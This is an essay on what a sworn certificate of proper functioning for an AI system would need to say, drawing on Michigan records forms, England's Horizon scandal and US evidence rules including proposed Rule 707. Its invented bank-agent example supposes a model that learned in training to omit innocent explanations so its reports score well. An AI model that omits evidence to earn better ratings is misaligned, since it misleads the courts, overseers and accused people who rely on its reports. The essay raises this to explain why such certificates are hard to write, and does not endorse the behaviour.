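# What a sworn certificate of proper functioning would need to say about an AI system

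## What a sworn certificate is and what "proper functioning" can mean

A certificate is a statement of fact about a record or a system, signed by a named person (the signatory) who is responsible for it, which a court or regulator accepts in place of live testimony. The certificate is sworn if the signatory makes the statement on oath or under penalty of perjury, and a knowing falsehood in it is then a crime. Banks, hospitals and police laboratories issue certificates mostly so that a records clerk doesn't have to travel to court to confirm that a printout came from the files. Sometimes the signatory also vouches for a machine. England once required such a certificate for computer evidence, and the *Federal Rules of Evidence* in the United States provide for one. AI systems now write documents that can end up in court files, and a court may want the same assurance that those systems were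 working properly.

Michigan has a plain example of the exchange. Under the Michigan Legislature's *Certified reproductions of state police records admissible as evidence* (1939), the director of the state police can certify that the department's files hold no record on some matter, and courts admit that statement "with like effect as testimony" from a member of the department. The opposing side loses its chance to cross-examine a witness about how she knows and whether she looked, and has only the certificate's wording to go on.

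### One form, line by line

The wording is often short. The Michigan State Police's *Certification of Records* (2025), a one-page form for the force's Forensic Science Division, opens with a sentence in which the signatory swears or affirms that four statements about the attached records are true "to the best of my knowledge and belief". In paraphrase, they are:

1. The signatory is the custodian of the records (the person in charge of keeping them), or an employee whose duties involve knowing how the organisation creates and maintains them.
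2. People with knowledge of the events made the records, or supplied the information in them, at or near the time.
3. The organisation kept the records in the course of its regular business.
4. Making such records was its regular practice.

The certificate then has spaces for the organisation, signature, date, name, title, telephone number, address and number of pages attached. Only the page count, along with a laboratory number if there is one, links the certificate to a particular set of pages.

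The statements closely follow the Michigan Supreme Court's *Michigan Rules of Evidence* (2026). Hearsay is a statement made outside the current hearing that a party offers as proof that the statement is true. Courts exclude it unless an exception applies, and Rule 803(6) contains one for business records. Lines 2, 3 and 4 of the form state the conditions for that exception, and line 1 establishes that the signatory is able to attest to them. Rule 902(11) then lets the party use the certificate instead of a live witness if it gives the other side written notice before trial and a chance to inspect both the record and the certificate.

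None of the four lines concerns accuracy. If an analyst misreads an instrument, types the wrong figure into a report within the hour and files it as usual, a custodian could still truthfully sign all four. Rule 803(6) puts the burden on the opponent, usually the party that knows least about how the record was made. The opponent can keep the record out by showing that its source, or the way it was prepared, indicates "a lack of trustworthiness".

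The text has hardly changed in twenty years. The Michigan State Police's *Certification of Records* (2005) has the same opening but omits "my", so the signatory swears "to the best of knowledge and belief". The current general-purpose edition of *Certification of Records* (2025), form DD-008, still omits the word.

### Oath, perjury, and "knowledge and belief"

Form DD-008 ends with a block for a notary public, the official before whom the signatory swears. The laboratory form has no such block, which could matter if someone signs a false statement. Under the U.S. Code, as reproduced in FindLaw's *Perjury generally* (2024), a person on oath before a competent officer commits the federal offence of perjury by wilfully signing any material matter "which he does not believe to be true". The maximum penalty is five years in prison.

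Under the U.S. Code's *Unsworn declarations under penalty of perjury*, a signed and dated declaration has the force of a sworn one for most purposes, even without a notary, if the signatory declares it true under penalty of perjury. FindLaw's *Unsworn declarations under penalty of perjury* (2024) reproduces the one-sentence formula. Prosecutors can charge a false declaration as perjury, according to the Department of Justice's *Perjury Cases*, part of an archived manual. Michigan's court rules allow something similar for many court papers, under *Applicability; Construction*. The laboratory form has no notary and uses only the words "I swear or affirm" instead of the formula, so it is somewhat unclear what a prosecutor could do about a false one.

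Under federal law, a signatory commits perjury only if they certify something they do not believe. The oath therefore protects against lying but not against honest error.

Both Michigan forms also soften the oath with "knowledge and belief", a phrase that has caused trouble in court. In *Emerson v. American Express Co* (1951), decided by the Municipal Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia, a customer sued for $3,000 over thirty travellers cheques that he had reported lost or stolen. A vice-president of American Express swore that, to the best of his "knowledge and belief", the company had paid all thirty to legitimate holders, but the company had produced only seventeen of them. The court refused to rest a judgment on the affidavit, partly because nobody could tell how much of it was knowledge and how much was belief. The company's counterclaim, which fared worse, depended on a translation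 that the translator "verily believes" to be accurate, made from what the vice-president "verily believes" to be a true copy of an Italian judgment. A company would have a similar problem if it certified an AI model on its supplier's word and the supplier relied in turn on a contractor's tests.

In *SCR v. Warshawsky* (2009), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, read "to my knowledge" as "I know that" and "upon information and belief" as having reason to believe something without personal knowledge. It left "to the best of my knowledge" undecided. The Tenth Circuit (2005), another federal appeals court, repeated the rule that courts must disregard "statements of mere belief". These decisions concern affidavits for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, where a written rule requires personal knowledge. Other areas of law allow the softer wording. The Michigan Legislature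 (1978) put "to the best of my information, knowledge and belief" into its declaration for probate papers and attached the penalties for a false oath. The phrase therefore does not void a certificate everywhere, but it keeps the reader from seeing what the signatory checked.

### Fact and opinion

A better certificate would separate what the signatory knows from what the signatory thinks. The U.S. Supreme Court (2015) explained this difference in *Omnicare*, a case about a company's statements to investors. The Court imagined a chief executive who states that her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market. If a competitor already sells one with a higher resolution, her statement of fact is untrue, even if she doesn't know about the competitor's television. If she had begun with "I believe", her statement would still have been true, because she did believe it.

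A statement that begins "I believe" can still mislead. In *Omnicare*, the Court held that a reasonable investor may take an opinion to imply something about its basis. "We believe our conduct is lawful" could mislead if the company had consulted no lawyer or if its lawyers had advised the opposite, but not merely because one junior lawyer had doubts that six senior colleagues did not share. Listeners will assume that a more specific opinion rests on more investigation. The case interpreted a securities statute and does not directly concern certificates in court, though the Court noted that the same principles apply throughout the common law of misrepresentation.

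England's Ministry of Justice publishes a statement of truth for expert witnesses in civil cases. In it, the expert confirms that the report makes clear which facts are within the expert's own knowledge, that those facts are true, and that the opinions are the expert's "true and complete professional opinions". Anyone who makes a false statement in it without an honest belief in its truth risks proceedings for contempt of court. The report must also name whoever carried out any test that the expert relies on, give their qualifications, and state whether the expert supervised the work. These requirements are a much better starting point for a certificate about an AI system than "knowledge and belief", because people other than the signatory will have run nearly every test.

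### Authentication and reliability

Authentication means showing that an item of evidence is what its proponent, the party offering it, says it is. Reliability, in evidence law, concerns whether the method behind a result can be trusted to give correct results. Even if no one disputes that a breath-test printout came from a particular machine on a particular night, the reading on it can still be wrong.

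The Michigan rules set different standards for authentication and expert testimony. To authenticate an item under Rule 901, a party needs only enough evidence to support a finding that the item is genuine. To present expert testimony under Rule 702, a party must show that the testimony is more likely than not the product of reliable principles and methods, reliably applied to the case. But authentication can also involve reliability. Rule 901 gives the example of evidence that describes a process or system and shows "that it produces an accurate result". A signatory who adopts similar wording is claiming that the system is reliable, but courts may not demand much proof of that claim when it is presented as authentication.

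### Three meanings of proper functioning

"The system was functioning properly" can mean that it ran as built, performed to a stated accuracy, or behaved as its developers intended. For many instruments, nobody needs to specify which of these meanings applies.

One signature can certify that a grocer's scale is running as built, that it is accurate, and that it does what its designers intended. An inspector can check that the parts are the approved ones and the seal is unbroken, which shows that the scale is running as built. To measure accuracy, the inspector can put a five-kilogram test weight on the pan and read the display. The designers intended the display to show the weight of whatever is on the pan, so the scale's purpose, specification and test are nearly the same. The reading also changes smoothly with weight, so a scale that is correct at one, five and ten kilograms will be close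 to correct at seven. If it reads wrongly, something has broken or drifted.

Even a scale can work exactly as its maker built it and still give false weights. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, publishes a handbook of requirements for weighing and measuring devices that many American states adopt. Its aims are accurate, repeatable measurement and devices that "do not facilitate fraud". If a scale has a hidden adjustment that takes fifty grams off every kilogram, an inspector may at least be able to find it by opening the case.

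Trained AI is different, and explaining why requires three terms. A model is the trained network, a very large set of numbers that a training procedure has adjusted over many examples until the outputs score well. A system is the model plus its instructions, tools, settings and surrounding software. Alignment is the extent to which a model acts as its developers intend, including when it could gain by doing otherwise.

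### The bank's review agent

Suppose a bank's compliance department runs an AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps. Every night the agent goes through the day's transactions, looks up account histories and writes a report on any customer whose activity seems suspicious. An outside developer trained the model. The bank wrote the instructions and connected the agent to its databases. One report describes eleven cash deposits over three weeks, each slightly below the sum at which the bank must notify the authorities, and concludes that the customer split the money to avoid being reported. Fourteen months later, a prosecutor offers the report as evidence at the customer's trial.

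The bank's records custodian could easily sign most of the Michigan form for this report. The line about people with knowledge is harder to apply, because cashiers may have supplied the deposit entries from their own knowledge, but no person supplied the agent's conclusion. The court needs a statement about the agent, and the three meanings of "proper functioning" differ on what that statement would say.

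One reason is that no full specification exists. Engineers wrote the training procedure, but nobody wrote the rule that leads from a list of transactions to the word "suspicious". "Running as built" therefore means only that the model files and instructions were the right ones and the software ran without a fault. The agent's report can still be wrong when all of that is true, so a false report is weaker evidence of a defect than a false reading from a scale.

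A language model's outputs also vary. The model typically builds its text piece by piece, drawing each piece from a range of likely continuations, so the same account history can produce a firm accusation on one run and a cautious note on the next. Small changes in the input, such as the order of the entries, can have a similar effect. A correct answer on a test case therefore shows less about the next run of that case, or about similar cases, than a correct reading on a scale shows about later readings, and accuracy has to be measured as a rate over many runs.

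A shop's scale is normally the same one the inspector tested, but an AI system may change after testing. In fourteen months, the developer may replace the model several times, and the bank may rewrite the instructions even more often. An error rate measured in March may therefore not hold for later versions of the system.

Accuracy is also different from intended behaviour. Suppose that in training, reviewers gave higher marks to reports that told a clear story, and the model learned to leave out innocent explanations, such as the customer's weekly market stall. If the bank's test counts only whether the agent flagged the right customers, the agent could score very well even though its developers would have forbidden these omissions. An agent that weighs the evidence just as its developers hoped will still make mistakes, because some innocent customers have records that make them look guilty.

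A certificate for the agent might therefore contain four different claims. The figures below are as invented as the bank.

| Claim | What the signatory might write | Which meaning it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Version and conditions of use | "The agent wrote this report on 3 March using the model files and instructions listed in Annex A, on the kind of account for which the bank had tested it." | Running as built |
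| Training | "The developer trained the model on the data described in Annex B, which included no records of this customer." | None directly; it is background to the others |
| Error rate | "In a test on 2,000 innocent customers the agent wrongly flagged 60, or 3% (95% interval 2.3% to 3.8%)." | Stated accuracy |
| Alignment | "I believe that the agent does not leave out or distort evidence, even where doing so would earn its report a better rating." | Behaving as intended |

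The claim about version is factual, and good logs could settle it. The claim about training is also factual, but the developer has the facts, so a bank employee who swore to them would be repeating what someone else believes. The error rate is a fact about a test, and applying it to this customer's report requires an inference. The alignment claim is an opinion. After *Omnicare*, a reader could fairly take it to imply that somebody had looked for omissions of that kind and that the signatory knew of no contrary results.

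## The certificate England required for computer evidence, and its repeal

England and Wales once required a certificate of proper functioning by statute. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 barred a computer's printout from evidence unless the party relying on it first showed that the computer had been working. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and courts have since presumed that computers work. From the same year, the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran or worked in its branches, using figures from a faulty accounting system called Horizon. This history is the closest thing to a field test of such a certificate, although most of the known failures came after the repeal.

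### What section 69 asked for

Christie (2023), in *The Law Commission and section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984*, reprints the section. A party who wanted to use a statement in a computer-produced document as evidence of a fact had to show that:

1. there were no reasonable grounds for believing the statement inaccurate because of improper use of the computer;
2. the computer "was operating properly" at all material times or, if it wasn't, the fault or stoppage had not affected the production of the document or the accuracy of its contents;
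3. the party had met any further conditions in rules of court.

The condition on improper use covers what people do, such as a clerk keying in false entries. The party can meet the condition on operation by showing either that nothing was wrong with the machine or that something was wrong but made no difference to this document. The second alternative is harder to support, because somebody has to know what the fault was and trace its effects.

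The party could prove all this with a written certificate or by calling a witness. Under Schedule 3 to the Act, the certificate had to identify the document, describe how the computer had produced it, and deal with the conditions above. The person signing had to hold a responsible position in relation to the computer's operation, and it was an offence for them to knowingly state something false. But they had to state things only to the best of their "knowledge and belief", the same soft wording as on the Michigan forms.

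### Who could vouch for the computer, and which faults mattered

Two decisions of the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, reduced what the section required. In *R v Shephard*, a store detective vouched for a simple computer that printed basic information on a till roll. The court held that she was fully qualified to do so (Elkington, 2024, *Establishing innocence when computer data indicates guilt*). A witness did not have to be a computer expert, and the evidence needed would vary from case to case.

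This seems sensible for a till, since a store detective who reads till rolls every week would probably notice if they stopped making sense. Critics feared that courts would be equally relaxed about complicated systems, and Christie argued that the ruling left section 69 "ineffective as a safeguard". That may be too strong, since a court that applied the words "vary from case to case" could have asked for an engineer's evidence when the computer was a national accounting network, although the decision didn't require it to.

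*DPP v McKeown* (1997) concerned a breath-alcohol machine, or intoximeter, whose clock showed the wrong time. A lower court had ruled the printout inadmissible because the prosecution could not prove that the computer was functioning properly. The House of Lords reversed this. The prosecution needed positive evidence only that the machine had properly processed, stored and reproduced the information it received, and the clock had no bearing on the alcohol reading. Lord Hoffmann described the purpose of section 69 as "a relatively modest one". The section did not require the prosecution to show that the computer's statement was likely to be true, which was a question for the magistrates or jury.

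Lord Hoffmann also said that nobody needs expertise in electronics to know whether a computer is working properly. Stephen Mason, a barrister who writes on electronic evidence, compared this to saying that nobody needs to understand the chemistry of ink to know whether writing works; words can be nonsense even when the ink is perfect.

After *McKeown*, "operating properly" was closest to the first of the three meanings of proper functioning, running as built. Even that meaning is hard to apply to software, because a program with a mistake in its code still runs exactly as built. Suppose the bank in the previous section had to certify its review agent under section 69. An officer could truthfully state that nobody had misused the agent and that its software had run all night without a fault, even if the agent had left the customer's market stall out of its report.

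### Why the Law Commission wanted it repealed

The Law Commission, the public body that recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, proposed repeal in 1995 and recommended it in a 1997 report. Christie sets out its five complaints:

- Section 69 missed the main causes of inaccuracy. The Commission relied on a remark by Colin Tapper, an Oxford law professor, that most computer error is either immediately detectable or comes from wrong data going in.
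- Advances in technology were making the section harder to comply with.
- A party who received a printout from somebody else's computer could not tell the court how that computer had been working.
- The section applied to evidence that came directly from a computer, but not to an expert's opinion that relied on one.
- The lower court's ruling in *McKeown* threatened to exclude evidence because of irrelevant faults. The House of Lords had removed this problem by reversing the decision.

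The third complaint is serious for AI, because a bank that uses another company's model is in that position. The fourth shows an inconsistency, but Parliament could have fixed it by requiring more of the experts. Christie mainly objects that the Commission concentrated on admissibility, meaning whether a court may hear the evidence, and neglected reliability. Christie also argues that the experts whom the Commission cited in support of repeal had wanted courts to examine reliability more closely.

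In 1995, the Inland Revenue, BT, the Crown Prosecution Service, the Department of Trade and Industry, and the Post Office wrote to the Commission asking for repeal without replacement.

Parliament repealed the requirement in the *Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999*. According to the Act's explanatory notes, courts now presume that a computer worked unless some evidence suggests otherwise. If it does, whoever relies on the computer must prove that it worked, and a prosecutor must prove this beyond reasonable doubt. The presumption came from older cases about mechanical instruments such as speedometers and traffic lights, and the Commission had seen no reason to treat computers differently.

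The Commission saw the danger to defendants, who might know nothing about the machine. It expected that such a defendant would need to produce very little to rebut the presumption. It also expected courts not to convict merely because the defence had failed to produce evidence of a malfunction "which it was in no position to adduce".

### Faults that users cannot see

Everything in that plan depends on computer errors being noticeable, and Ladkin, Littlewood and colleagues (2020), in *The Law Commission presumption concerning the dependability of computer evidence*, attack that assumption. They think Tapper was describing clerical systems, and they give examples of serious errors that nobody noticed at once:

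- Intel sold a Pentium processor that got some divisions wrong. Apart from its maker, nobody appears to have noticed until a mathematics professor added one to a set of older machines and compared the results.
- NASA specialists spent several person-years looking for a software fault that could make certain Toyota cars accelerate unintentionally, and found none. An expert witness later found one after about three person-years of work. Toyota disputes that it caused the incidents.
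- Prosecutors in Wales accused nurses of falsifying patient records because the entries did not match the hospital's computer. The trial collapsed when a technician from the manufacturer admitted the real cause of the discrepancies.

According to Ladkin and colleagues, most software contains between 1 and 100 defects per thousand lines of code, and generally only carefully built safety-critical software reaches the low end of that range. A million-line program would therefore contain between 1,000 and 100,000 defects. Many would never affect a printout, but nobody can list all the defects in advance.

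This argument counts against section 69 as well as the presumption. Engineers can prove that a large program operates correctly only if they build it using mathematical proof techniques from the start, and most of the industry does not. Even then, the proof may fail because the program is too complex, or a hardware change may disrupt software that has no logical mistakes. Read literally, section 69 required something that almost nobody could supply, and a signatory who certified that a large system "was operating properly" was stating a belief.

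Ladkin and colleagues accept the presumption for some simple devices. A laboratory blood test can check an intoximeter, and independent agencies inspect the mechanisms that stop traffic lights showing green in conflicting directions. For larger systems, engineers can estimate the chance of failure over a stated period, to a stated level of confidence. The UK's nuclear regulator requires such estimates for software in emergency systems. The estimates depend on long operation and careful records of every failure, which most businesses don't keep.

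### Horizon

Fujitsu supplied Horizon, the system the Post Office used to keep its branches' accounts. When Horizon showed that a branch was short of money, the Post Office often blamed the sub-postmaster who ran the branch. Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025) write in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* that the Post Office and Fujitsu both assured courts that Horizon was robust. Defendants had to answer those assurances without access to the system's code or logs, and usually without money for an expert.

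Users could not have found some of the faults, even by checking the screen carefully. Christie describes a bug known as the "receipts and payments mismatch", in which Horizon showed a branch's account as balanced while the central system recorded a discrepancy, for which the branch was liable.

Individual challenges failed for years, and only a group action by sub-postmasters got the system examined properly. Mr Justice Fraser gave the judgment known as Horizon Issues in December 2019. According to the Bentham's Gaze briefing *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, the main finding was that software errors in Horizon could have caused apparent shortfalls in branch accounts, with no theft or fraud. The finding did not establish what had happened in each branch, but it was enough for the body that investigates miscarriages of justice to send a record number of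 convictions to the Court of Appeal.

According to Elkington, over 900 people were convicted of theft and false accounting between 1999 and 2015. The Law Commission's safeguard, that a defendant would need to produce very little evidence, did not protect them. They had to point to something wrong with Horizon before anyone had to prove that it worked, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence.

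### The dispute over reform

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), which closed that April. In September 2026 the ministry's website still listed no outcome.

By then some members of the House of Lords had lost patience. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill to reinstate section 69. She argued that the presumption had in effect reversed the criminal burden of proof in some cases (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*). She withdrew the amendment and proposed a different one in March (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The new amendment would have abolished the presumption without reviving the certificate. A court could have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably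 could, or if the court was "reasonably satisfied" that it was reliable.

The March version is the better draft. Nearly every criminal case now includes computer evidence, so requiring proof for every timestamp would produce a great many certificates that nobody reads. Requiring it only for evidence that someone can reasonably challenge would save most of that effort. But a person who suspects a glitch would still have to justify the challenge without access to the system that produced the evidence, a problem Baroness Kidron raised in the same debate.

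Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew this amendment too. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, had the impression from a meeting that the minister wanted to use the Criminal Procedure Rules instead of legislation. He also said the minister had told him that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. He pointed out that the courts in those countries were still functioning.

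Progress through the rules has been slow. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Agenda* (2026) for 1 May included a related item, on hearsay and direct evidence from the same computer, but it was narrower than the presumption and aimed to encourage compliance with conditions already in statute. The next amendments, the Committee's *Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), made in June, left the part on hearsay unchanged. Procedure rules may also be unable to abolish the presumption. The Committee's *Minutes* (2026) for 12 June record its view that such rules cannot determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law, and the presumption about computers is common law too. The Committee could perhaps still require more disclosure.

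Researchers disagree about what should replace it. Bentham's Gaze recommends two stages when someone challenges computer evidence on reasonable grounds. The parties would first look for documents that any well-run system should already have, including records of known bugs, audit reports and evidence that the operator controls changes properly. If these were missing or revealed problems, a closer examination would follow. Lawal and colleagues consider both section 69 and the presumption outdated. They want the prosecution to prove reliability beyond reasonable doubt, with the most scrutiny for complex AI systems and the least for simple regulated devices. They would also require police reports and witness statements to include a disclosure if a generative AI tool helped write them.

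Harold Thimbleby, one of the four critics of the Law Commission, argues in *A framework to update the Common Law presumption* (2025) that both digital technology and the people who develop it need regulation, and he offers a framework for updating the presumption on that basis. This is consistent with his earlier paper with Ladkin, which suggested that requiring proof of correct operation would be feasible only after a law had required developers to build critical systems in a provable way. If that is right, the engineering rules that apply before a certificate is signed limit how good the certificate can be.

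Elkington disagrees and argues that the law on the presumption does not need to change. Prosecutors in England already have a legal duty to disclose material that could help the defence. If the Post Office had disclosed what it should have, Elkington argues, defendants could have challenged Horizon's data before and at trial, and courts could have avoided the miscarriages of justice. Elkington proposes making it a crime to withhold evidence collected for a prosecution, and having judges warn juries about digital evidence, much as they already do about eyewitness identification.

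A defendant can do more with a list of known bugs than with a signed statement that the computer was working. But disclosure works only if the prosecutor holds the right records and recognises what they mean. Defendants cannot easily ask for what is missing because, as Bentham's Gaze points out, they are unlikely to know which documents would reveal an error. Prosecutors also had a duty to disclose throughout the Horizon prosecutions. Elkington's criminal penalty might make them take it more seriously, but it would not help where the prosecutor had never received the supplier's bug records.

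### Whether the old certificate would have caught Horizon's faults

Section 69, at least as courts applied it, probably would not have exposed Horizon's mismatch bug. A Post Office manager who had used Horizon for years and seen no sign of trouble could have signed the certificate honestly, because *Shephard* did not require an expert and "knowledge and belief" did not require an investigation. The bug would have looked like normal operation to that manager, just as it did to the sub-postmasters.

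Some evidence also comes from the years when section 69 was still law. Lord Beamish, another campaigner, told the Lords in February 2026 that a Northumberland postmistress whom the Post Office had prosecuted in 1998 had only just had her conviction overturned (Parallel Parliament's collection of Baroness Kidron's contributions, 2026). In March he described a group of fewer than thirty cases involving Capture, a faulty program that branches used before Horizon. The first of these was then on its way to the Court of Appeal. Section 69 did not prevent the 1998 conviction, but this is weak evidence about the certificate itself, since a defendant who pleaded guilty would never have tested one.

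The strongest argument for the old rule is that the prosecution would have had to produce a signed statement about Horizon before relying on its figures at trial. The defence could then have asked the court to hear the person who signed it in the witness box. A Fujitsu engineer who knew about the mismatch bug could not honestly have signed that Horizon was operating properly at all material times. Under the other alternative in section 69, the engineer would have had to state that the fault had not affected this branch's accounts, and support that by checking the branch's transactions against Fujitsu's records of the bug.

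## How American evidence rules treat certified machine output

As written, the US federal rules require more than section 69 did, which was proof that a computer was operating properly. Rule 901(b)(9) of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires evidence that describes a process or system and shows that it "produces an accurate result". Since December 2017, Rule 902(13) has let a party supply that evidence in a signed certificate instead of calling a witness. But judges need only modest proof to accept the certificate, and the rule's drafters had simpler machines in mind. Their original note to Rule 901(b)(9), from the early 1970s, gave X-rays as the familiar example and computers as a more recent one.

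### What the two rules ask for

Rule 901(b)(9) doesn't state how accurate a system must be, on what inputs, or who must have measured it. In the invented test from the first section, the bank's review agent wrongly flagged 3% of innocent customers. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer could disagree about whether that is accurate enough, and the rule sets no maximum error rate. The judge only has to decide whether a reasonable jury could find that the agent is accurate, as with other kinds of authentication.

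A party who wants to use a certificate under Rule 902(13) has to do four things:

1. Show that the record came from an electronic process or system that produces an accurate result.
2. Find a "qualified person" to certify this. The rule does not define the phrase, but the committee's 2017 note sets a test for the certificate: its contents must be enough to authenticate the record if the signatory gave them as testimony at trial. A custodian who knows only how the bank files the agent's reports would therefore be a poor choice.
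3. Put the certificate in the form that business records require, either sworn or declared under penalty of perjury.
4. Give the other side reasonable written notice before the trial or hearing, and let it inspect the record and the certificate. The rule sets no number of days. The 2017 note recognises that an opponent may need to hire a technical expert, which affects how much notice is fair.

A valid certificate settles only authenticity. The opponent can still object that the record is hearsay or irrelevant, or that using it violates a criminal defendant's right to confront witnesses. The opponent can also object that the information is unreliable, even though the signatory certified that the system is accurate, because the certificate only had to meet the low standard for authentication.

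### Nineteen opinions on accuracy

Federal judges seldom write about Rule 901(b)(9). *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the online edition of the Texas Law Review, found only nineteen federal opinions on the rule from January 2020 to 1 April 2026, twelve in civil cases and seven in criminal ones. The courts treated the evidence as admissible, or potentially admissible, in twelve of the nineteen. Nearly all the evidence came from devices such as phones, computers and GPS trackers. The party offering the evidence relied on the rule in only two cases. Usually the judge or the opponent brought it up.

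In two of the opinions, the courts rejected certificates that left out accuracy. In the Eastern District of New York, the government offered spreadsheets of encrypted messages between a defendant and others, with a "Certificate of Authenticity". The judge refused to admit them as a class because the certificate did "nothing to establish the origins or reliability of" the information. In the Southern District of Mississippi, a party offered data on a UPS truck's movements. The court held that the data was not self-authenticating because the certificates did not address the accuracy of the system that produced it. The Michigan police form would probably fail under Rule 902(13) for the same reason.

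These decisions are encouraging for anyone who wants certificates to be meaningful. But the sample excludes certificates that nobody challenged or that a judge accepted without a written opinion, and some of those may have omitted any statement about accuracy without anyone objecting.

### Imwinkelried's case for repeal

Edward Imwinkelried, a law professor who specialises in evidence, thinks that Rule 901(b)(9) is in the wrong place. The other examples in Rule 901(b) are ways to authenticate one item, such as a letter or a recording, while Rule 901(b)(9) concerns a system that can produce any number of items. To show that such a system is accurate, somebody has to validate it by testing it on cases with known answers. He argues that courts should not judge validation by the low standard for authentication, and he wants the rule repealed.

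The confusion can also make authentication too hard. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, once wrote that a party offering a Google Earth image would have to establish Google Earth's "reliability and accuracy". Strictly, the party should have to show only that the image came from Google Earth. With AI, the opposite mistake seems more dangerous. A judge could authenticate an output on just enough evidence of accuracy, and everyone in court could then treat its reliability as settled.

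Daniel Capra, a law professor and reporter (chief drafter) to the federal committee on evidence rules, agreed that the words about accuracy are misplaced. He advised against repeal because courts might need the rule for simple devices such as electric scales and blood pressure machines. No such device appeared in the nineteen opinions, and thirteen of them mentioned testimony from a witness with knowledge as an alternative. The Texas essay therefore suggests that repeal would disrupt little. However, repeal would remove a check on accuracy, because a witness with knowledge has to say only what the item is. Certificates would still be subject to that check, because Rule 902(13) has its own wording about accuracy.

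### How AI output can avoid the test for experts

If an expert uses AI to reach an opinion, the party calling the expert must meet Rule 702's reliability standard. But a party can offer the AI's output without an expert, and *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes two ways to do so. Judge Jesse Furman chairs the committee, which is mostly judges and lawyers.

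A party can offer machine output directly, with a certificate under Rule 902(13), or call a witness who merely "pressed the button", such as someone who ran a facial recognition search without knowing how the software works. Neither the person who signs the certificate nor the witness claims to give an expert opinion, so it is unclear whether Rule 702 applies. The hearsay rule probably doesn't apply, because its remedy is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

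A single piece of software can produce both data and opinion. Cellebrite makes tools that investigators use to copy the contents of phones. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, told the committee in May 2026 that a plain copy may not need an expert. But if investigators then use an AI tool to find patterns or infer relationships in the copy, she argued, the result is an opinion and courts should test it as one. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, said at the same meeting that a judge can currently admit such a conclusion through a lay witness without applying Rule 702.

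The bank agent's report also mixes copied records with conclusions. The eleven cash deposits are entries copied from a database. A financial investigator would probably have to testify as an expert to give the conclusion that the customer split the money to avoid being reported. One certificate for the whole report could bring both into evidence.

### Proposed Rule 707

The committee considered closing this gap by amending Rule 702, but it had just amended that rule, in 2023, and did not want a passage about machines in a rule meant for all experts. It drafted a new Rule 707 instead. In May 2025 it voted 8–1 to publish the draft, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, by the law firm Proskauer. The public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026.

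The committee received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. Capra then prepared three new versions, which differed mainly in their requirements for experts. The strictest required an expert both to satisfy the judge and to testify at trial. Another required an expert only to satisfy the judge. Committee members preferred the third, which ordinarily requires an expert to satisfy the judge but allows exceptions.

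| | August 2025 text | May 2026 redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | "Machine-generated evidence" that would count as expert testimony if a witness gave it | The same, but only for products of "artificial intelligence" |
| Exemption | Output of "simple scientific instruments" | Facts that courts accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps |
| What the party must show | That the evidence meets Rule 702's requirements | The same requirements, written out in full |
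| Expert | No express requirement | Ordinarily required; other proof suffices only "in exceptional circumstances" |
| Notice to the other side | Mentioned only in the accompanying note | Required by the rule itself |

A note attached to the redraft lists questions that a judge would usually consider:

- Are the inputs good enough, and does the training data represent the people involved in the case?
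- Has anyone validated the process in circumstances sufficiently like those of the case?
- What records does the system keep, what does it delete, and can anyone reproduce or audit the output?
- Have people independent of the developer evaluated the system, and can they and the opponent get access to it?
- Has the opponent learned enough about how and why the process works, including what a human expert would have had to disclose?

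The note also covers AI whose results nobody can explain. It advises courts to find, in most such cases, that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. On its own, that advice would exclude most large language model output, including the bank agent's report, because nobody can state the rule that led the agent from the transactions to its conclusion. But the note also allows an expert to support reliability by describing how the developer trained the system and showing, for example through validation studies, that it has a low error rate. For most modern AI, admission would depend heavily on how good those studies are.

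### The arguments over the rule

Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad because it could include emails, faxes and plain copies of phone data. The switch to "artificial intelligence" partly addresses that complaint. The Department of Justice still objects that many tools combine AI with other technology, and that the redraft's definition differs from the Department's own. The redraft's definition, taken from a 2020 statute, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. It does not require the system to have learned from data, so it might also cover a simple scoring formula written by hand.

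The Justice Department would prefer no Rule 707. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, told the committee that parties were not yet offering AI evidence without experts, and that judges could already demand an expert. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant because the existing rules on experts handle sophisticated computer analysis, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). That objection is weak because Rule 707 applies only when no expert testifies.

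The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said the problem already exists, especially in criminal cases. Owens said federal defenders were seeing such evidence come in. Each side has an interest, since prosecutors want to use these tools and defenders have to answer them. But defenders' reports of actual cases are better evidence than the department's belief that the problem has not arrived, because courts seldom write opinions about evidence that goes unchallenged.

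Some critics feared that the rule would make matters worse. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) supported its goals but argued that the August text would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. Its concern is understandable, because a rule that sets conditions for offering AI evidence without an expert also confirms that parties may do so. Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Roth is right about the current law, and the redraft's preference for an expert should discourage parties from offering AI evidence without one.

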